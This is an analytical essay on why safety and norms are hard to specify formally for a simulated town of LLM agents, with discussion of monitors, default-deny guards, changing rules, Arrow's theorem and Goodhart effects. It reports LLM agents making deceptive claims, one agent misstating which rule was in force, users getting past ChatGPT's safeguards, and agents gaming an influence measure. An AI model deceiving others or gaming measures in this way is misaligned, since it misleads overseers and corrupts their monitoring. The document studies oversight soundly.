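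Records can be wrong as well. In the mixed world, the town hall marked a proposal to create a new agent called Lux as "implemented", and residents prepared a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared among the residents. A predicate based on the proposal's status would have counted an agent that did not exist.

An unreliable test causes the most trouble for rules that ban an action outright. The five towns logged an average of about 14,000 actions each. If a classifier wrongly flagged one honest action in a thousand, a town with no deception would get about 14 false flags, and a monitor would have an even chance of reporting a violation within the first 700 actions. Unlike a ban, a limit on the rate of deception could allow for such errors if someone had measured them.

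### Well formed and wrong

A formula can fail to express what its author meant even if its predicates are perfect. For example, G (complaint → F hearing) is the formula for "every complaint eventually gets a hearing". If residents file fifty complaints and the court then holds one hearing, about the last of them, the formula is still satisfied. Its author probably wanted each complaint to get its own hearing. That requires a formula that begins "for every complaint c", because nobody can list the complaints in advance.

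Language models often make such mistakes. In the PDDL benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only about a quarter to a third of the translations kept their intended meaning. They call this danger false assurance, because a verifier may correctly prove that a plan satisfies the wrong formula. The benchmark covers planning problems, so it does not measure the error rate for rules about a town.

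Grammar checks cannot catch these errors, but an author can find them by looking at examples. If a run with fifty complaints and one hearing is labelled "satisfied", an author who sees it will probably notice the problem. This method works only for situations that someone thinks to try.

### Blocking whatever is not listed

An operator who knows the list is incomplete can forbid everything not on it. In *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, Halpern and Rêgo analyse a logic in which a proposition may be true, false or undefined in a given state. A guard could treat "theft" as undefined for a call to an unlisted tool and block every call for which theft is true or undefined. It would then block the pond tool until someone described its effects.

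Emergence World already blocks some calls by location, and Akkil and colleagues suggest stronger gates that a machine could check, such as signed authorisations and contracts that state what a tool may change. For example, a contract could let the payment tool change only the payer's and payee's balances. The guard would reject any other change, so the designer would list what may change instead of facing the frame problem of listing everything that must stay the same.

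A guard of this kind also blocks useful inventions. The two tools that agents wrote in Emergence World were harmless, but the guard would have blocked them until a reviewer cleared them. If agents invent faster than people can review, either the queue grows or the reviews become superficial. If the list never grows, the town is no longer open-ended.

Blocking also works poorly for general-purpose tools. Emergence World has a tool that runs Python code in a sandbox, and one log entry can stand for any program. Speech is even broader, because residents can trade votes, spread a rumour or found a currency by talking. A guard that allowed only sentences with known effects would have to block most conversation.

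### Finding group behaviour that nobody named

Instead of blocking novelty, a program might detect it. Most methods for detecting emergent behaviour require someone to choose in advance what to measure, such as the centre of a flock of birds. Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, try to avoid this. They build on a method by Aleš Kubík and describe each agent by a formal grammar, a set of rules for writing symbols on a shared tape. The words on the tape encode the state of the system. They then calculate

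emergent states = L(whole) − L(sum)

where L(whole) contains the states that the agents can produce when they interact, and L(sum) contains those obtained by adding up their separate behaviours without interaction.

In a simplified version for the toy fishery, each fisher can catch at most 10 tonnes a month. A lone fisher who starts with a full lake never leaves less than 90 tonnes, but six fishers together can leave 40 in the first month and nothing in the third. If L(sum) contains only the stocks that a lone fisher can leave, the program flags the empty lake even though no one has defined "collapse".

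But it also flags 80 tonnes, which two fishers can leave every month without harm. Szabo and Teo distinguish emergent states from the properties of interest that an analyst extracts from them. Someone still has to judge which of them are bad, and in doing so writes a specification after the fact.

The calculation also takes a lot of computation, since the number of combined states grows very quickly as agents are added. Szabo and Teo reduce it by measuring how much the agents interact, and they tested the method on simulated flocking birds. Their method allows agents of different types and lets agents join or leave. But a grammar has a fixed alphabet, so the program can discover unnamed combinations of facts only if the alphabet already has a symbol for each fact. The method also needs a grammar for every agent, and nobody has one for a language model.

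### Revising the list while the town runs

The remaining option is to let the vocabulary grow. The town could require every tool proposal to state which existing predicates the tool can make true, and whether it creates anything new that can be owned, damaged or used up. The reviewer would then check the specification along with the code.

A new predicate can be applied to past events only if the log recorded the facts it depends on. If the town redefines theft on the ninth day as any loss of credits without consent, a program can apply the new definition to the first eight days only if the log recorded both every balance and whether each loss was consented to. If the new definition concerns IOUs and the log never recorded who held them, the program cannot apply it to the earlier days. It therefore helps to log more than the current rules need.

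Revising the list can help when inventions meet Hughes and colleagues' learnability condition, meaning that past inventions make later ones easier to predict. An operator who keeps studying the log can then improve the list. If inventions are unrelated, each revision covers a tool that already exists but doesn't help the operator predict the next one. Revision also comes after the event, so an operator who adds "private pond" to the vocabulary once the lake is empty improves the specification too late to save the fish.

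### Can anyone specify safety for the open world?

The most ambitious answer to these problems is guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes this family of approaches for powerful AI systems in general. In each approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

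Dalrymple and colleagues base their case on the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A million miles of safe driving is evidence only about similar conditions, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to the car. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the situation to bridge building in the 1870s, before engineers had a better theory, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within a decade.

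Under the proposal, the world model should include every potential future effect that bears on the specification and, if feasible, err on the side of including too much. For an unknown tool, this means assuming that the tool might do anything. A proof that the lake survives would then fail unless a guard blocked unknown tools, so in an open-ended town the proposal again means blocking by default, with its drawbacks.

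Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "causation" are hard to formalise and that specifications tend to differ substantially from what people meant. They suggest defining harm separately for each context, or using several specifications at once, possibly learned from data. Where nobody can define the bad behaviour formally, they would accept an estimated upper limit on the probability of harm. But estimating that limit also requires some way to recognise harm when it occurs.

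*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the gap can be closed. It argues that no single utility function can capture human values, because they are mostly implicit and evolved in layers, at different times and for different contexts. If this is right, a complete definition of harm is impossible. The argument is weaker against narrower specifications such as "the stock never falls below 5 tonnes", which do not require a theory of value. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* also questions how far machines should share human values, given that developers can specify an AI system's norms as constraints.

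The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple led at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its plan included a general-purpose workflow in which AI systems would help produce models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page now lists that part as cancelled. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, Dalrymple said he expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon anyway, so funding a dedicated team to develop them seemed much less valuable. The cancellation is therefore not evidence that specifying the open world failed.

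ARIA moved its effort to the mathematical and software tools, and Ammann, the programme director, has since set out a revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA says the programme is shifting towards applications and will probably start with cybersecurity and microelectronics. A chip has a fixed set of signals, and a programming language defines the meaning of every instruction, so much of the vocabulary exists before anyone writes a specification. Success in these fields would be valuable, but it would provide little evidence about a town whose residents can invent new kinds of property.

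## What happens when the norm itself is disputed or changes?

When a new kind of property appears, a town has to add words to its specification. Residents can also change what the existing words cover. Suppose a town has 80 punches and 20 thefts a month, all of them crimes, and the residents vote to legalise punching. The crime rate falls by 80%, although everyone behaves as before.

What counts as a crime depends on the rules, so "the crime rate stays low" is a requirement on both the rules and conduct. A specification has to state which rules it refers to.

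### Recorded crime in England and Wales

In April 1998 the British government changed how police forces count crimes. According to Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament, the two main changes were to include every offence that a jury could try and to move closer to counting one crime per victim. In April 2002 police forces adopted a new standard, which the Office for National Statistics says required them to record any allegation that would be a crime in law, unless they had credible evidence to the contrary.

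A minister estimated in Hansard (2004) that the 1998 rules raised total recorded crime by 14% and the 2002 standard raised it by 10%. Together, they would have raised the total by about 25% even if conduct had not changed. Over roughly the same years, crime measured by a household survey fell by 25%. The survey relies on people's own accounts of what has happened to them, so police recording rules do not affect it.

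Counting rules have kept changing since. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) describes a 2017 rule that required police to record two crimes if one of them was harassment, stalking or controlling behaviour. The Home Office reversed it in 2023. The regulator warns that such revisions make it hard to tell a real change in crime from a change in recording.

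### A constitution that agents could amend

Emergence World's constitution is not final under its first article, and agents can amend it if 70% of them all agree. The agents in the Claude world passed twelve measures within the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a requirement that public research claims be testable. By the end they had added 32 articles, compared with 15 in the mixed world and 12 in the Gemini world.

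None of this affected the crime figures, because Akkil and colleagues used the same definition of crime whatever the agents enacted. They also did not measure whether the agents obeyed the articles they passed.

The new articles complicated the count of deceptions. The 11 deception flags that Akkil and colleagues set aside in the Claude world came from two declared experiments, which measured how agents reacted to false claims. The town's articles on testable claims rewarded such work, and the researchers called the flags' status a definitional choice. The agents had written down what they intended to do, so the facts are not in dispute, but it remains an open question whether a lie told in a declared experiment breaks the norm.

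### Three ways to specify a norm that can change

One option is to keep the original norm fixed. "No theft" is then written as G ¬theft, where theft keeps its first-day meaning however the residents later vote. This keeps the figures comparable over time, as the household survey does by repeating the same questions about victims' experiences every year. But the formula doesn't reflect anything the residents have decided since. Taking someone's credits would still count as a violation after all the residents had agreed to share them and let anyone take them, and breaches of a rule passed on the fifth day would go undetected.

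Another option is to index the norm to time, so that an act is a violation if the rules in force at that moment ban it. For each action a, this is

G (a → ¬banned_a)

where "banned_a" is a basic predicate that an amendment can switch on or off. The formula follows the town's own decisions, but the town can satisfy it by repealing every ban. Police statistics have a similar weakness, since a rise or fall may come from the rulebook.

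This option also requires a reliable record of which rules are in force. In the mixed world, Flora announced that Article 15 was active although the town had rejected it. A monitor that took its rules from residents' statements would have enforced the rejected article.

The remaining option is to specify only how rules may change:

G (amended → approved by 70%)

This is a safety property, and a guard can enforce it by counting votes before an amendment takes effect. The property doesn't restrict what the rules say, so seven of the ten agents could legalise stealing from the other three.

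Even the amendment procedure needs interpretation. The constitution requires approval from 70% of all agents, while the platform's description refers to the eligible agents present. If five of ten agents attend and four vote in favour, the proposal has 80% support among those present but 40% among all agents. In the mixed world, the three survivors were all of the living agents but only 30% of the original ten. Agents can also use the amendment article to change the article itself. If seven agents lower the threshold to 51%, the designer must decide whether the specification still requires 70%, which is again a choice between a fixed norm and an indexed one.

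For the Claude world, the three options give different totals. If the fixed norm is the classifier's definition, which covers any deliberate false claim about the world, all 29 flagged actions were deceptive. Under the rules in force, the number depends on how one reads the articles on testable claims and whether any rule banned lying. If only the amendment procedure matters, none of the 29 was a violation.

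Once the residents have settled such a question, their answer can be simple to write as a formula. They might allow a false claim if its author registered it beforehand and corrects it within seven days. A program could check both conditions from the log if it could already recognise a false claim.

### Why contracts have gaps

Lawyers and economists have long studied agreements that do not settle every case. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares these agreements with the reward functions that designers give to AI systems. An ideal contract would state what each party owes in every possible situation. Real contracts fall short because people cannot foresee every situation, drafting is expensive, and a court may be unable to verify some facts. The parties may also leave a gap deliberately, expecting to renegotiate or to have a judge fill it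 later with better information.

Even a contract that looks complete can leave out part of what the parties meant. In one example, a seller promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The text does not excuse the seller if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer if the peas are rotten.

The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases still walks around it, knowing that a court might award damages, their employer might fire them, and other people would disapprove. In effect, outside institutions and norms have added a term to the worker's contract.

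Adding "never break a vase" to the reward would not solve the general problem. The worker should perhaps break the vase to deliver boxes of medical equipment to trauma patients, but perhaps not if the vase is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose building AI systems that can predict, as people do, which actions a community would punish.

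Language models have since made part of this easier. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can already infer that a stray phone probably belongs to someone and a sweet wrapper doesn't. But an agent's common sense doesn't give the monitor a formula, so proving that agents never break a vase wrongly still requires an exact test for "wrongly".

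### Appropriate here, inappropriate there

Leibo and colleagues argue that no single standard of behaviour could fit every setting, because what is appropriate depends on the situation, people's roles and their culture, and can change quickly. Someone can make a critical joke about their own father, but a friend who agrees too warmly gives offence. Similarly, the same model may be allowed to swear as a comedy-writing assistant but not as a kindergarten teaching assistant.

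A formula can handle some of this with a longer predicate. The designer replaces "appropriate(action)" with "appropriate(action, role, place, community, time)" and fills in a table. This is harder for what Leibo and colleagues call implicit norms, which people follow and enforce but cannot state as a rule, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. A classifier could learn these from examples, but it would make some errors and need new examples whenever the norm changed.

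They also reject the idea that a society rests on a hidden goal that all its members share. In their view, people disagree about fundamental values and still live together, because laws, courts and customs settle their conflicts. Appropriateness can help with this, but they note that it can also sustain terrible practices such as slavery. So an agent that accurately predicts what its neighbours will punish may still behave badly if their norms are bad.

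### What a designer can still fix

If societies depend on ways of settling conflicts, a designer may be able to specify some properties of an environment before its residents agree on values. The designer can write procedures, rights and hard limits as formulas even while the residents disagree about everything else.

The designer can specify procedures, such as the number of votes needed to amend a rule and a deadline for hearing complaints. Another procedure is a ban on retroactive punishment, under which the town may punish an act only if a rule banned it when the agent did it. The designer can also specify who decides when the rules are silent. Economists who study incomplete contracts treat this authority as central, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield report the result that it should go to the party whose unspecified decisions most affect the joint outcome.

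A right can be a claim about what an agent is able to do, which alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses. "Whatever anyone does, a living agent i can still get a complaint filed" is

⟨⟨⟩⟩ G (aliveᵢ → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ F filedᵢ)

Checking such a formula can expose gaps that are easy to miss. In Emergence World, an agent must be at the police station to file a complaint, and arson closes a building for four hours. If the police station can burn like other buildings, other agents can take away the right to file complaints without a vote by repeatedly setting the station on fire.

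Hard limits are conditions that no amendment may change, such as G (stock ≥ 5) for the lake. They can fail if the designer chose them badly or if circumstances change. For example, a permanent limit of 50 tonnes a month on the total catch protects a full lake that holds 100 tonnes. If the lake's capacity falls to 80, agents who take the full 50 tonnes leave 30, which double to 60. The next harvest leaves 10, which double to 20, and the third empties the lake. A limit of half the current stock would still protect the lake after its capacity fell.

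People can also dispute which rights and limits to fix. With this approach, fewer questions need answers in advance, but someone still has to choose those answers.

### Arrow's theorem

Residents could vote on a disputed norm. Suppose three equal groups of residents disagree about deception, and the options are to ban all lies, allow lies only in declared experiments, or allow all lies.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
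|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban all | Experiments only | Allow all |
| B | Experiments only | Allow all | Ban all |
| C | Allow all | Ban all | Experiments only |

Group C wants the same rule for everyone and ranks an exception for experiments last. Two thirds of the residents prefer a total ban to that exception, two thirds prefer the exception to allowing everything, and two thirds prefer allowing everything to a total ban. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

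Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn a finite number of people's rankings of at least three options into one collective ranking. No such rule meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of individual rankings and never produces a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
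- The collective order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.

A designer can get around the theorem by relaxing one of its conditions. If people's rankings follow a common scale, majority voting works. Here, the scale could run from strict to lenient, and the circle would disappear if nobody ranked the middle option last. A points system, in which each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, always produces a ranking if it allows ties. It violates the third condition, because adding or removing an option can reverse the order of two others. A designer can also ask how strongly people feel, which rankings don't show, but this requires a way to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's.

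Emergence World's 70% rule avoids some circles by favouring whatever is already in force. In the example, every change has the support of only two thirds, so none passes, and the outcome depends on where the town started. With four options, the rule no longer prevents a circle. Suppose ten agents form groups of 3, 3, 2 and 2 with these rankings:

- 3 agents: W, X, Y, Z
- 3 agents: X, Y, Z, W
- 2 agents: Y, Z, W, X
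- 2 agents: Z, W, X, Y

Only one group opposes each change as the town moves from X to W to Z to Y and back to X, so each change gets at least seven votes. The town could keep amending its constitution by its own procedure and cycle through the same four versions forever.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Arrow in arguing that a coherent standard for a whole society will inevitably conflict with some people's values. Arrow's theorem is narrower. It rules out a method that works for every possible disagreement, but a particular town's preferences may not form a cycle, or its people may agree. The theorem also doesn't make voting rules hard to specify, since each one has an exact definition.

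### When measuring conduct changes it

Even a norm that everyone accepts can stop working once someone enforces it through a measure. In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when policymakers use it for control. In the same decade, the social scientist Donald Campbell warned that the more decision-makers rely on a social indicator, the more people corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it measures.

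Robert Lucas made a related point about economic forecasts. People's behaviour depends on the policy they live under, so patterns observed under one policy may not hold under another. Suppose six fishers face a heavy fine for catching more than 10 tonnes, and each takes 8. The fine may be the reason they take only 8, so an operator can't conclude from their catches that it is unnecessary.

Police records illustrate both Campbell's warning and the benefits of measurement. Inspectors found that forces in England and Wales had recorded only 80.5% of the crimes reported to them in 2014. After years of inspections, the figure had risen to 92.4%. But the Office for Statistics Regulation heard that some forces now recorded doubtful cases as crimes for fear of failing an inspection, and the inspectorate estimated that several forces were over-recording in some way.

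Emergence World anticipates similar behaviour. Agents there can restore their "influence" by writing blog posts, so an LLM reviewer rejects posts that are too short, have little content or lack a picture. This makes the measure harder to game, although an agent could still write long, illustrated posts that nobody needs.

One remedy is to tie rewards less closely to what is measured. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on agents who have several tasks, only some of them measurable. A school that pays teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. In a town, heavy fines for punching might push agents towards threats, which the crime count doesn't include.

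### When does a measure settle down?

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes predictions that affect what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Let θ be the prediction rule and D(θ) the distribution of outcomes after people respond to it. The rule θ is performatively stable if no other rule would predict better on D(θ).

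Suppose an operator publishes a forecast of θ thefts for next week, and residents guard their credits more carefully when the forecast is high, so that an average of 12 − 0.5θ thefts occur. A forecast of 12 leads to 6 thefts. Using each result as the next forecast then gives 9, 7.5 and 8.25. The numbers approach 8, which is stable because a forecast of 8 leads to 8 thefts.

If residents react more strongly, so that the number is 20 − 1.5θ, a forecast of 8 is still stable. But an operator who starts at 10 and always forecasts last week's number gets 5, then 12.5, then 1.25, moving further from 8 each time.

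Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated updating converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

1. The loss, which measures the prediction error, is strongly convex. It curves upwards by at least some amount γ, so each distribution of outcomes has one clearly best prediction.
2. The loss is smooth. Its slope changes at a rate of at most β as the prediction or the outcome changes.
3. Outcomes are not too sensitive to the prediction. Changing θ by one unit shifts the distribution by at most ε, and ε is less than γ/β.

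For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. In the first town ε is 0.5, and in the second it is 1.5. *Performative Prediction* also shows that convergence can fail if any one of the conditions does not hold, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats that convergence is then not guaranteed.

A stable point also exists under weaker conditions, namely when the possible predictions form a closed, bounded and convex set, the loss is convex and continuous, and ε is finite, however large. A sudden jump in behaviour breaks the last condition. Suppose the town hires guards whenever the forecast probability of a theft is at least 50%. Guards prevent every theft, and without them a theft always occurs. No forecast is stable, because a theft occurs exactly when the forecast is below 50%. An operator who keeps updating alternates between 0% and 100%. Always forecasting exactly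 50% gives the smallest squared error.

A stable prediction also may not be the best one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases where the only stable point has the largest error of all, when each rule's error is measured on the outcomes that rule causes. In its example, this happens whenever ε is above half the limit γ/β, so between that value and the limit, updating reliably leads to the worst point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the outcome. L can be large, so the two results are compatible.

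The loss measures only the accuracy of the forecast. For example, a prediction of eight thefts a week in a town may be stable and accurate even if residents want no thefts.

The theory also assumes that the same prediction always produces the same distribution of outcomes. This may not hold in a town that amends its rules. If the residents legalise some thefts or double the penalty, their response to a forecast of 8 may change, and the operator then has to search for a stable point again.
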